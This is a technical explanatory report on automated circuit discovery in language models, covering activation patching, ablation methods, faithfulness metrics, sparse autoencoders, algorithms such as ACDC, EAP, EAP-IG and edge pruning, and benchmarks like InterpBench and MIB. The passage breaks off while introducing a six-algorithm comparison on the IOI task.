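# How far automated circuit discovery can be trusted

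## What does an automated circuit discovery pipeline do?

Automated circuit discovery uses software to find circuits in a neural network. A circuit is a subset of the network's parts and connections that carries out one behaviour, such as picking the right name to finish a sentence. Automated circuit discovery belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a model does from the computations inside it. Most of the work concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots, which predict the next piece of a text. Researchers call the model under study the target model.

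People found the first circuits in language models by hand, one experiment at a time. That is slow, so algorithms now do much of the search, and other language models write descriptions of what the search finds. Developers hope that others will rely on the results. Google DeepMind (2025) listed auditing and debugging AI agents among the intended uses of Gemma Scope 2, a collection of such tools for its Gemma models.

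### The model as a graph

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each one. Every part of the model reads from this stream and adds its output back. Attention heads move information from one token's position to another's, while MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers transform the information at a single position. Heads and MLP layers are the model's native components. At the end, the model turns the stream at the last position into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. A higher logit means a more probable token.

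Each component adds its output to the residual stream without overwriting what is already there. The stream at any depth is therefore the original input representation plus the outputs of all earlier components. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats this decomposition as central to the field. Researchers can use it to draw the model as a graph, with components as nodes and an edge wherever one component's output reaches another's input.

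GPT-2 small is the usual test case. It has 144 attention heads, twelve in each of its twelve layers, plus twelve MLP layers. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) counts 158 nodes after adding the token input and the final logits, and roughly 32,000 edges. There are far more edges than nodes because each component feeds every later one and each head has three separate inputs: a query and a key, which together determine where it attends, and a value, which determines what it copies. A circuit is a subgraph of this graph. There are too many subgraphs to test them all, so any method has to take shortcuts.

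### A circuit found by hand

In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, a model has to complete a text such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with "Mary". IOI has become one of the most studied tasks in the field. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out by hand how GPT-2 small does it. They measured performance by the logit difference, which here is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 examples, the difference averaged 3.56, and the model gave the correct name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

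Their circuit contains 26 attention heads in seven classes. Three classes do most of the explaining:

- Duplicate token heads act at the second "John". They attend back to the first "John" and write a signal that this name has already occurred, and where.
- S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, John) act at the last word. They pick up that signal and steer later heads away from both occurrences of "John".
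- Name mover heads also act at the last word. They copy whichever name they attend to into the output, and with "John" suppressed, that name is mostly "Mary".

Two further classes, previous token heads and induction heads, supply the duplicate signal by another route. The remaining two are negative name movers, which push against the correct answer, perhaps as a hedge against confident mistakes, and backup name movers, which normally contribute little but take over when the ordinary name movers stop working. Wang and colleagues expected the behaviour to collapse when they disabled all the name movers at once, but the logit difference fell by only 5%.

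Later researchers use this circuit as a reference circuit, comparing an algorithm's output against it. The reference is good but incomplete, because the hand analysis covered only attention heads, and GPT-2 small cannot do the task at all when every MLP layer after the first is switched off.

### Activation patching

The basic experiment behind most of this work is activation patching, which replaces an internal signal with the signal from another input to see how the output changes. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes it as three runs of the model, which go as follows for the sentence above.

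1. In the clean run, the researcher feeds in the original sentence, saves the output of every head, and notes the logit difference. It is positive, since the model favours "Mary".
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher changes the second "John" to "Mary", giving "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". Now "John" is the right answer and the logit difference turns negative.
3. In the patched run, the researcher feeds in the corrupted sentence again but overwrites one head's output with the value saved from the clean run. Everything after that head computes as usual.

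If the patch moves the model back towards "Mary", the head carries information about which name is repeated. Patching each head in turn gives a map of the heads that matter, but the map depends on the choice of corrupted sentence. Both sentences here call for a person's name, so a component that only detects that a name should come next behaves the same in both runs, and patching it changes nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the method traces only the difference between the two prompts.

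Patching can also run in the opposite direction, with corrupted values going into the clean sentence, and the two directions can give different results. Suppose a behaviour needs both head A and head B. Restoring A alone in a corrupted run doesn't bring the behaviour back, because B is still wrong, but corrupting either head in a clean run visibly damages it. If either head is enough on its own, restoring one works, and corrupting one seems harmless. Backup name movers create roughly this second situation, so the ordinary name movers look less important than they are.

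Patching heads one at a time misses some of the circuit's heads. Zhang and Nanda tried it on this task over 500 prompts, using the name swap above and measuring logit difference. It flagged three of the four S-inhibition heads but only one of the three name movers. Wang and colleagues had relied on path patching, a finer version that changes the signal only along chosen connections. They had also spent a lot of time looking at what individual heads attend to.

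### Three ways to remove a part

Researchers test a whole circuit by switching off, or ablating, everything outside it. Zero ablation, one of three common methods, sets a part's output to zero. This is simple but arbitrary, since later components may depend on the part's usual average output. Wang and colleagues also found the results noisy.

Mean ablation replaces the part's output with its average over a set of texts. This keeps whatever is constant across those texts and removes whatever varies, so the choice of texts matters a lot. Every IOI sentence repeats one name, so an average over IOI sentences would preserve information about that repetition, which is part of what the circuit is supposed to compute. Wang and colleagues instead averaged over sentences with three unrelated names.

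Resample ablation inserts the value the part took on one other input, such as the corrupted sentence. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, prefer it. One argument for it is that zeros and averages can push a model into states it would never reach by itself. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, warn that the choice of ablation may change which circuit a method recovers for the same model and task.

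### The faithfulness score

Faithfulness measures how closely a circuit reproduces the full model's output when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, use the common form:

faithfulness = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term is a score on the same measure, here the logit difference. "Clean" and "corrupted" are the full model's scores on the two sentences. "Patched" is the score when the circuit carries its clean signals and the rest of the model carries corrupted ones. Suppose the full model scores 3.5 on the clean sentence and −3.5 on the corrupted one, and the patched run scores 2.1. Then faithfulness is (2.1 + 3.5) / (3.5 + 3.5) = 5.6 / 7 = 0.8, which means the circuit recovers 80% of the gap between the corrupted and clean scores.

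A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model on this measure, and 0 means it recovers nothing. Scores can fall outside this range. For instance, a circuit without the negative name movers could favour "Mary" more strongly than the full model does and so score above 1. Barez and colleagues also point out that the fraction can become very large when the clean and corrupted values are close together.

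Papers put different things into the formula, so comparing percentages across them is risky. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses the model with all its components ablated as the zero point. Khadka compares the model's whole distribution over next tokens, not just two names. The hand-found IOI circuit scores 87% by a simpler rule. The circuit's logit difference is 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, a shortfall of 13%.

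### Features, sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Heads and MLP layers are coarse units, and a single one may do many unrelated jobs. Many individual neurons also respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts. A popular explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Researchers therefore use a trained dictionary to look for features, which are directions in the model's activations (its internal signals) that they take to stand for one concept each. Barez and colleagues caution that superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis, and that not every concept seems to correspond to a single direction.

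The standard tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that takes in an activation *h*, a list of *d* numbers, and computes a much longer list *z* of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero. It then computes an approximation *ĥ* of the activation by adding up the directions of the active features, each weighted by its strength. In the basic version, training minimises ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁. The first term penalises bad reconstruction, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers hope that a sparse description will also be understandable, and it often is, but training does not guarantee this because neither term measures whether features correspond to meaningful concepts.

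An SAE describes a signal at one place in the model but does not explain how the model computed it. Transcoders address this for MLP layers. A transcoder learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, again using a few active features from a large dictionary. Researchers can then substitute transcoders for the MLP layers to get a replacement model whose computation runs through features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, lists published comparisons that disagree on whether transcoders or SAEs are more accurate. In one of them, transcoders did strictly worse than SAEs at all six layers tested in Gemma 2 2B.

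These dictionaries are large. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs and transcoders trained on every layer of Gemma 3 models at five sizes. The download page for *gemma scope 2 4b it*, the part of Google's collection for one of those models, lists SAEs with about 16,000, 64,000, 256,000 and one million features. Each transcoder in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), a study of the Qwen-3 models, covers a single layer and has 163,840 features. At one minute per feature, a person would need nearly seven working weeks to look through the smallest of the Gemma dictionaries. A 30-layer model with Qwen-sized transcoders would have 4.9 million features, or about 40 years of full-time work. Deciding what a feature means would probably take longer than a minute, so anyone who wants to use whole dictionaries has to automate the interpretation of features as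 well as the search for circuits.

### The stages of the pipeline

Conmy and colleagues described the manual workflow in 2023 and automated one step, the repeated patching that removes unneeded connections. People still chose the behaviour, built the prompts and interpreted the remaining parts. Pipelines have since expanded to cover steps before and after patching, and a full one now has five stages.

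1. Decompose the target model into units, either its own components or the features of a trained dictionary.
2. Select the units and connections that matter for the behaviour. Some methods search for a circuit over a whole set of prompts. Others draw an attribution graph, which shows how features contributed to one another and to the output on a single prompt.
3. Label the selected units. In auto-labelling, a language model reads examples of text on which a feature is active and writes a short description of it.
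4. Write an account of how the labelled units produce the behaviour together.
5. Use the account, for example to predict what the model will do on new inputs, to change its behaviour, or to audit it for behaviour that its developers did not intend.

Many projects stop partway through the pipeline. For example, Punzo and colleagues studied how models tell that "The victim was examined by the" calls for a person while "The victim was blinded by the" calls for a thing or event. They built 9,532 pairs of such sentence openings, used an algorithm to rank the edges of four models by estimated importance, and kept the smallest circuit in each model that reached 85% faithfulness. That circuit contained 1.74% of the edges in Qwen 3 4B and between 7% and 13% in the other three models. This work covers stages 1 and 2. It produces a scored list of edges, which does not yet explain how the models make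 the distinction.

The choice of units in stage 1 affects what can go wrong later. Splitting a model into heads and MLP layers loses nothing, because their outputs add up exactly to the residual stream. A dictionary only approximates the model, so a feature-based pipeline has an error before the search begins. The advantage of features is that a labeller has some chance of describing each one in a sentence.

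### Counting the mistakes

A false positive is a part, connection or label that the pipeline reports but that isn't involved, and a false negative is one that is involved but that the pipeline misses. Precision is the share of reported items that are correct, and recall is the share of correct items that the pipeline reports.

Suppose an algorithm searches GPT-2 small for the IOI circuit and returns 30 heads, 21 of which are among the 26 in the reference circuit. The other nine are false positives, and the five reference heads it missed are false negatives. Its precision is 21/30, or 70%, and its recall is 21/26, or 81%. The false discovery rate is the *expected* share of a method's reported findings that are false positives, meaning the average over many searches. A method that holds this rate at 10% may still report a larger share of false positives in a particular search.

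Readers can easily confuse this with the false positive rate, the share of all *uninvolved* items that the method wrongly reports. In circuit discovery the two can differ greatly because almost everything in the model is uninvolved. If the true circuit contains 100 of 32,000 edges, a method that finds all 100 and has a false positive rate of 1% also reports 319 edges that do not belong, so about three quarters of its findings are false.

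All of these figures require a reference circuit to compare against, and reference circuits made by hand contain mistakes. If an algorithm reports an MLP layer for the IOI task and the reference circuit contains only attention heads, the layer counts as a false positive even if it contributes. Mueller and colleagues avoided this problem for one task by training a model to perform IOI through a circuit they had specified in advance. They therefore knew which edges belonged to the circuit, which nobody knows for an ordinary language model.

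## How do the algorithms decide which parts belong to a circuit?

In principle, a researcher could find a circuit by patching every edge separately and keeping those that change the output. But GPT-2 small has roughly 32,000 edges, and each would need its own run over the whole set of prompts. Larger models have more edges, and each run takes more compute. The main algorithms therefore either make the search more systematic or replace the patching experiments with estimates.

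### Removing connections one at a time

Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC), an algorithm by Conmy and colleagues, starts with the whole graph and removes edges, working from the output back towards the input. It treats each edge as follows.

1. Replace the signal on the edge with its value from the corrupted prompt, leaving all earlier removals in place.
2. Measure how far the output has moved from the full model's. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ.
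3. If the removal raised the divergence by less than a threshold τ, remove the edge for good. Otherwise put it back.

The circuit consists of the edges that survive, so its size depends on τ, and there is no rule for choosing the right τ. On the IOI task, a run at τ = 0.0575 kept nine heads, none of them negative name movers. A run at τ = 0.00398 kept 443 edges. This larger circuit included negative name movers, but also a number of heads that the hand analysis had not documented.

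The choice of measure also affects which parts are kept. When Conmy and colleagues used the logit difference instead of KL divergence, they didn't recover the negative name movers at any threshold. This is expected because removing those heads improves the score. In one run of an early version that maximised the logit difference, the shrinking circuit's score ranged from 1.5 to 5.0, falling below the full model's score at some points and rising above it at others.

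Since removals are permanent, the order of testing can also change the result. Conmy and colleagues saw this on an induction task, where a model has to repeat whatever followed a word when it appeared earlier. They got better circuits by testing each layer's heads in increasing numerical order, although the numbering is arbitrary.

### Estimating every removal at once

Edge attribution patching (EAP) avoids the separate experiments. It uses gradients, which measure how fast the output score changes when a signal changes slightly. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimate the effect of corrupting an edge as

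estimated effect = (corrupted signal − clean signal) × gradient at the clean signal

A signal is a list of numbers, so the method multiplies entry by entry and adds the results. One run on the clean prompt and one on the corrupted prompt supply the signals. A single backward pass, the same computation developers use in training, supplies all the gradients. EAP then ranks the edges by the absolute size of their estimates and keeps the top *k*.

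The formula assumes the output changes in a straight line, at the slope measured at the clean signal, so its estimate is off wherever the model's response is curved. Suppose the output is z², and corrupting an edge takes z from 1 to 0. The true effect is 0² − 1² = −1. The gradient of z² is 2z, which equals 2 at the clean value, so EAP's estimate is (0 − 1) × 2 = −2, twice the true effect.

EAP can also underestimate an edge's effect. Suppose the output equals z up to a ceiling of 1, and corruption takes z from 2 to 0. The output again falls by 1, but it is flat around z = 2, so the gradient and the estimate are both zero and EAP discards an edge that matters. With KL divergence as the measure, this happens to every edge, because KL divergence is at its minimum of zero when nothing has been corrupted, and all its gradients there are zero. EAP therefore needs another measure, such as the logit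 difference.

Syed and colleagues checked the estimates against real patching in a small four-layer model that fills in variable names in Python documentation. The match was weak, with a straight line through the points accounting for 27% of the variation (R² = 0.27). They took the line's slope of 0.531 as a sign that EAP makes effects look about twice as large as they are, but this is doubtful. If EAP simply doubled every effect, its scores would be twice as spread out as the true ones. If the line is an ordinary least-squares fit, its slope and R² mean that the spreads are nearly equal, so the low slope mostly reflects scatter. For some outlying edges, they did show directly that the response was curved and that EAP overestimated the effect.

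### Averaging the gradient between the two prompts

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) proposed EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and clean inputs. In the z² example, the gradient falls steadily from 2 to 0 as z goes from 1 to 0, so its average is 1 and the estimate is (0 − 1) × 1 = −1, which is exactly right. In practice the method samples only a few points. Hanna and colleagues use five, which in this example are z = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, so the average gradient is 1.2 and the estimate is −1.2.

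A real model is more complicated because EAP-IG mixes the numbers that represent the two prompts' tokens at the input, then runs the whole model on each mixture. This shifts every signal in the model at once, whereas a patching experiment changes only one edge. Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG's estimates for single edges were still inaccurate, with errors nearly as large as EAP's.

EAP-IG nevertheless gave better circuits. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, its circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's. Its scores correlated with real patching effects at above 0.8 on every task, always higher than EAP's. When Hanna and colleagues compared all the edges, EAP came closer to the true ranking, but most edges hardly matter for a circuit. EAP-IG agreed better with real patching among roughly the top 50.

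The difference was large on subject–verb agreement, where the model has to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb. EAP missed the edge from the token input to the first MLP layer, which this task depends on, and its circuits were completely unfaithful until they reached 1,000 edges. On IOI, when the measure was logit difference, circuits from both gradient methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits built from real patching scores quickly passed 0.8.

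A list of high-scoring edges may also fail to form a working circuit, since it can contain a head with no route from the input or no route to the output. Hanna and colleagues therefore build the circuit backwards from the output. At each step they add the edge with the largest absolute score among those leading into a part already in the circuit. This ensures that every part has a route to the output, and they then delete any part with no route from the input. In the agreement task, this deletion removed every edge from EAP's circuits of 100 and 200 edges. Ranking by absolute score also allows the circuit to include parts that work against the correct answer, such as the negative name movers.

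### Learning which edges to keep

Edge pruning selects edges by training. It gives every edge a value between 0 and 1, called a mask. An edge carries its clean signal when its mask is 1, the corrupted signal when it is 0, and a mixture of the two in between. Training adjusts all the masks together to keep the output close to the full model's while pushing most masks to 0. The method then rounds each mask to 0 or 1.

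Because training adjusts the masks together, it can account for interactions between edges, which EAP misses by scoring each edge separately. But this training takes many steps and more memory. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) reports using 32 H100 processors for CodeLlama-13B, which has 13 billion parameters. It also notes that circuits in large models can still contain hundreds of edges after heavy pruning, too many for a person to interpret easily.

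### Parts that back each other up

Suppose a later part of the model outputs the larger of two signals, A and B, which are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Corrupting either signal alone doesn't change the output, because the other is still 1. A method that scores each edge separately therefore gives the edges carrying A and B a score of zero and drops both, which makes the output fall to 0.

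ACDC behaves differently because each component it removes stays removed during later tests. If it tests A first, the output doesn't change, so it removes A. When it then tests B, the output drops from 1 to 0, so it keeps B. The circuit reproduces the behaviour but shows only one of the two routes, and which one depends on the order of testing. Conmy and colleagues confirmed this in a toy model with two interchangeable heads, where ACDC kept one and discarded the other. Edge pruning also tends to keep one, since a second edge makes the circuit larger without making it more faithful. Makou and colleagues argue that small changes in the inputs can change which one is kept.

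*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes these cases as logic gates. In an OR gate, either input is enough, as with A and B above. In an AND gate, the receiving part has an effect only if all its inputs are present. In an ADDER gate, each input contributes its own share. The three gates respond differently to the two directions of patching, noising (putting corrupted signals into a clean run) and denoising (putting clean signals into a corrupted run). The table gives the receiving part's effect on the output, in KL divergence, which Chen and colleagues measured for pairs of edges in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. The last two columns show which inputs a method finds if it tests each edge separately.

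| Gate | Both inputs kept | One removed | Both removed | Noising finds | Denoising finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.50 | 0.02 or 0.04 | 0 | both | neither |
| OR | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0 | neither | both |
| ADDER | 0.65 | 0.32 or 0.36 | 0 | both | both |

Most circuit discovery uses noising alone and so has trouble with OR gates. Chen and colleagues propose using both noising and denoising. ACDC then adds an edge's effect in the clean run to its effect in the corrupted run, and removes the edge only if the sum is below the threshold. In the example, corrupting A in the clean run still changes nothing, but restoring A in the corrupted run raises the output from 0 to 1. The sum is large, so A stays, and B stays for the same reason. The extra work at most doubles the running time.

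To test this, they removed each finished circuit from the model and measured how well the rest of the model could do the task. If the circuit contains all the routes, little ability should remain. After they removed 100-edge circuits for IOI, the remaining accuracy was as follows.

| Method | Noising only | Noising and denoising |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 73% | 63% |
| EAP | 74% | 51% |
| Edge pruning | 76% | 66% |

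EAP gained the most, as the theory predicts, because it misses both inputs of an OR gate, while ACDC and edge pruning usually keep one. The combined circuits were more faithful than the noising-only ones for EAP and about as faithful for the other two methods.

For EAP, the remedy amounts to adding the gradient at the corrupted prompt to the gradient at the clean one. This gives twice the score of a simple baseline that Hanna and colleagues had already tried, which averages the two gradients. That baseline clearly beat EAP, and EAP-IG outperformed it on only one of the six tasks. EAP-IG should also handle OR gates better than EAP does, because its blended inputs weaken both signals together until the output responds to them, but Chen and colleagues tested only plain EAP.

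They also use the two directions to sort edges by type. Edges found only by noising count as AND, those found only by denoising count as OR, and those found by both count as ADDER. On IOI, the OR gates mostly joined heads of the same class, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head. The AND gates mostly joined heads of different classes. For example, induction heads needed input from both duplicate token heads and previous token heads. This fits the idea that OR gates are backups and AND gates combine different steps.

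The labels for individual edges are less reliable. ACDC's noising run keeps one input of an OR gate and its denoising run keeps both, so the rule labels the input that both runs keep as ADDER. The sorting also depends on the two circuits being about the same size. If one is much larger, some of its ADDER edges are missing from the other and get labelled AND or OR instead. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that other kinds of gate may exist, such as XOR, whose output requires exactly one input to be present, and that comparing the two circuits cannot identify them.

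### Where in the sentence a part matters

The standard versions of these methods give each edge one score for the whole prompt, though a head may do different jobs at different positions. In the Python model, one head does two jobs at two positions. Conmy and colleagues could not separate them with ACDC because they had left positions out of the graph to save time. They did split the graph by position for a task about gendered pronouns, but this multiplies the number of edges to test.

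Adding up scores across positions can mislead in two ways. An edge that scores +100 at one word and −95 at another totals only 5, so a method may discard it even though it matters a lot at both. An edge that scores 10 at each of twelve words totals 120 and outranks one that scores 100 at a single crucial word. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) measured both effects with EAP on IOI in GPT-2 small, comparing the top 1% of edges under different ways of combining the scores. Allowing positive and negative scores to cancel changed 17.1% of the list, and adding up many small scores instead of taking the largest changed 17.5%. Using different samples of prompts with the same method changed less than 4%.

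An alternative, position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), scores each edge separately at each position. It also scores connections between positions, which run through attention. For an attention head at a given word, PEAP estimates how the model's output would change if the query at that word, or the key or value from an earlier word, came from the corrupted prompt.

Prompts of different lengths are hard to compare token by token, because the fifth token of one may have nothing to do with the fifth token of another. Haklay and colleagues handle this with a schema, a list of labelled spans that appear in the same order in every prompt. In one task, the model has to complete "The war lasted from 1453 to 14" with a later year. Here "war" is labelled as the subject, as is the longer "Black Plague" in another prompt. The method adds up the scores within each span and averages these totals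 over prompts.

The language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet can write and apply the schema. Its schemas worked better when Haklay and colleagues also told it which tokens most influenced the target model's answer, and the resulting circuits were about as faithful as those from human schemas. Without this information, Claude put all four digits of the starting year in one span, while the human schema separated the first two from the last two.

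On the year task, position-aware circuits reached similar faithfulness to circuits without positions, with orders of magnitude fewer edges. Some of this difference arises because a circuit without positions includes each chosen edge at every word, and every copy counts towards its size. Position-aware circuits are still more informative, since they show where in the sentence each part acts. But the method requires every prompt to have the same spans in the same order, so it suits test sentences built from templates much better than ordinary text.

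### What the methods cost

ACDC runs the model roughly once for every edge it tests. Conmy and colleagues report that an IOI search with 50 prompts took eight minutes on one A100 processor when they treated each head as a single unit, without splitting it into query, key and value. Larger searches on GPT-2 small, which kept more than a tenth of the edges, sometimes took several hours. EAP takes two forward passes and one backward pass regardless of the number of edges, and EAP-IG with five steps takes about five times as long as EAP. Edge pruning is slower than EAP on small sets of prompts.

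To save computation, researchers have combined methods, using a fast one to narrow the search and a more careful one to finish it. Syed and colleagues got better results on the Python task by running ACDC on the edges EAP had kept than by using EAP alone. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* describes a similar combination of attribution patching and edge pruning, which ran 46% faster than the baseline algorithms without losing faithfulness. On IOI, it kept S-inhibition heads that attribution patching alone cuts when the circuit has to be very small. However, a hybrid cannot recover anything the first method removed. Plain EAP may remove both inputs of an OR gate, so if it is used first, it has to keep many more edges than the final circuit will.

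Gradient methods suit large models because they need less computation than patching, but limited computation also makes them harder to check at that scale. When Hanna and colleagues moved from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and Pythia-2.8B, they left out circuits based on real patching because finding them took too much computation. They also cut the evaluation to 100 examples per task, since measuring faithfulness took longer than finding the circuits. EAP-IG still did at least as well as EAP, but without the patching results they could not measure how far either method's estimates were from the true effects.

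## How often do they recover mechanisms that are already known?

Comparing a method's estimates with real patching shows how well it approximates patching, but not whether the resulting circuit is right. To check that, researchers need a reference circuit. They can use one that people worked out by hand in an ordinary model, such as the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, or build a model around a mechanism they chose in advance.

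Hand-found circuits come from normally trained models, so they test a method on the kind of network people want to understand. But they may be incomplete or partly wrong. The people who found them also relied heavily on patching, so a patching algorithm's results may match them partly because it misses the same things. A planted mechanism largely avoids these problems, but success on an artificial model may not carry over to an ordinary one.

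### Planting a mechanism

Tracr is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that the resulting models differ greatly from trained ones. Most of the weights and activations in a compiled model are zero, and it has no superposition. An algorithm could do well on such a model by discarding the parts that are always zero.

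InterpBench is a set of 86 small transformers that implement known circuits but have more realistic weights. Of these, 85 follow Tracr programs and one follows a simplified version of the IOI circuit. To make one, Gupta and colleagues assign each step of the program to a head or MLP layer in a new transformer, then train the transformer to meet three conditions.

1. It gives the right answer on ordinary inputs.
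2. If an assigned component's output comes from a different input, the answer changes just as the program's answer would after the same swap.
3. If an unassigned component's output comes from a different input, the answer stays the same.

An earlier training method lacked the third condition, and its models did part of the computation outside the planned circuit. Adding the condition largely fixed this. When Gupta and colleagues replaced components' outputs with their averages, only components in the circuit affected the model's output. When they replaced the outputs with zeros (zero ablation), some components outside the circuit also had an effect. This may mean that even these answer keys are slightly wrong, although zero ablation is unreliable.

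They compared five methods on the 16 main models by edge AUROC, the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen circuit edge above a randomly chosen edge outside the circuit. A perfect score is 1, and chance is 0.5. ACDC beat plain EAP and two versions of subnetwork probing, which learns masks much as edge pruning does. It was statistically indistinguishable from EAP-IG. Plain EAP did poorly, perhaps partly because the training left the models with very small gradients.

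A method can have a high AUROC and still return many wrong edges. In the earlier example, a method that finds all 100 circuit edges among 32,000, along with 319 wrong ones, would have an AUROC of at least 0.99. Error counts are more informative here. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* that EAP-IG included an average of 0.54 wrong edges per InterpBench model and missed 1.65 correct ones. EAP included 0.85 wrong edges, and missed edges made up 72% of its errors.

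On these models, the methods leave out real edges more often than they add false ones. This may not hold in GPT-2 small, which has far more edges outside the circuit. The balance also depends on the cutoff, since a stricter one adds fewer false edges but misses more real ones.

### Early results and the MIB benchmark

The first tests of automated discovery used circuits that researchers had already found by hand. Conmy and colleagues concluded in 2023 that ACDC and subnetwork probing recovered most of the circuits known from earlier work, and that ACDC with zero ablation fully recovered the circuits of toy models. These tests did not show a clear difference between the two methods, but InterpBench later did. The amount recovered also depends on the threshold, as the two IOI runs described earlier show.

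Mueller and colleagues built MIB to compare methods on more models and tasks. Its tasks are IOI, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object named in the prompt, and grade-school science questions from the ARC test. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B (about 8 billion parameters). The circuit results cover 11 combinations of model and task.

Precision and recall require a known circuit, so for these ordinary models MIB measures faithfulness instead. Each method produces circuits of several sizes, from 0.1% of the edges upwards. MIB plots faithfulness against the share of edges kept, then computes two scores.

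- The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve. Higher is better, and it rewards parts that help the model give the correct answer.
- The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1. Lower is better, and it rewards circuits that behave like the full model, including parts that work against the correct answer.

Leaving out the negative name movers can raise faithfulness above 1, which improves CPR but worsens CMD. Mueller and colleagues separated the two scores because earlier papers had used "faithfulness" for both goals.

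Neither score is very sensitive to small circuits. The horizontal axis runs evenly from 0% to 100% of the edges, so half of it covers circuits that keep more than half the edges. A method whose circuits recover nothing at sizes up to 1% and everything from 2% onwards would have a CMD of only about 0.015, close to the best scores in the benchmark. In GPT-2 small, even 1% is about 320 edges.

The table compares CMD on three ordinary model-task pairs with edge AUROC on Mueller and colleagues' planted IOI model. EAP-IG (inputs) is the version described earlier, and EAP-IG (activations) is a slower variant that blends signals inside the model. UGS (uniform gradient sampling) learns masks.

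| Method | Planted IOI, AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2 small IOI, CMD (lower is better) | Qwen 2.5 IOI, CMD | Qwen 2.5 multiple choice, CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Patching every edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG (inputs) | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG (activations) | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| UGS | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |

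Mueller and colleagues judged EAP-IG (inputs) the best method on average over both faithfulness scores, but it did slightly worse than plain EAP on the planted circuit. Patching every edge separately had the best CMD on IOI in GPT-2 small and the worst AUROC on the planted version of the task. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples, because patching is slow, and that effects measured one edge at a time may not predict what happens when many edges are removed at once. Too few examples can't be the whole explanation, because the AUROC was well below 0.5 and noise should pull it towards 0.5.

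This is only one planted circuit, and random scores averaged 0.44 on it instead of the expected 0.5, so small differences in that column mean little. Still, the methods that best reproduce behaviour are not always the best at recovering the known circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reports that the worse of two circuits of equal size can even score higher on faithfulness.

Later entries improved on MIB's faithfulness scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes eight methods from three teams. One team averaged the scores from EAP, both versions of EAP-IG and edge pruning, which raised CPR for IOI in GPT-2 small to 2.43, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG (inputs). At 2.43, the circuits favoured the right name more than twice as strongly as the full model did, averaged over circuit sizes, so a CPR that high is a poor guide to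 whether the circuits explain the full model.

Another team recalculated the scores on resampled prompts and dropped edges whose effect kept changing sign. Together with other changes to edge selection, this gave some of the best CMD scores, including 0.02 for IOI in GPT-2 small. But on multiple choice in Llama it scored 0.45, much worse than plain EAP's 0.09. A third team scored whole paths through the model and got 0.02 for IOI in GPT-2 small but 0.57 for the same task in Qwen. The published results don't include planted-circuit scores for any of the new methods, so it is unclear whether they recover known mechanisms any better.

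### Six algorithms on the IOI task

Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison using CircuitKIT, a software library they present in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*. They ran six algorithms on IOI in GPT-2 small and compared each one's 15 top-scoring parts with 15 reference heads from the circuit researchers had found by hand.

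Three of the algorithms are new to this report. EAP-GP resembles EAP-IG but adjusts the path between the two prompts to suit the model. IBCircuit trains masks that limit how much information passes through each part of the model. CD-T (contextual decomposition for transformers) splits each signal into a relevant and an irrelevant part, then follows both through the model to measure how much of the relevant part reaches the output.

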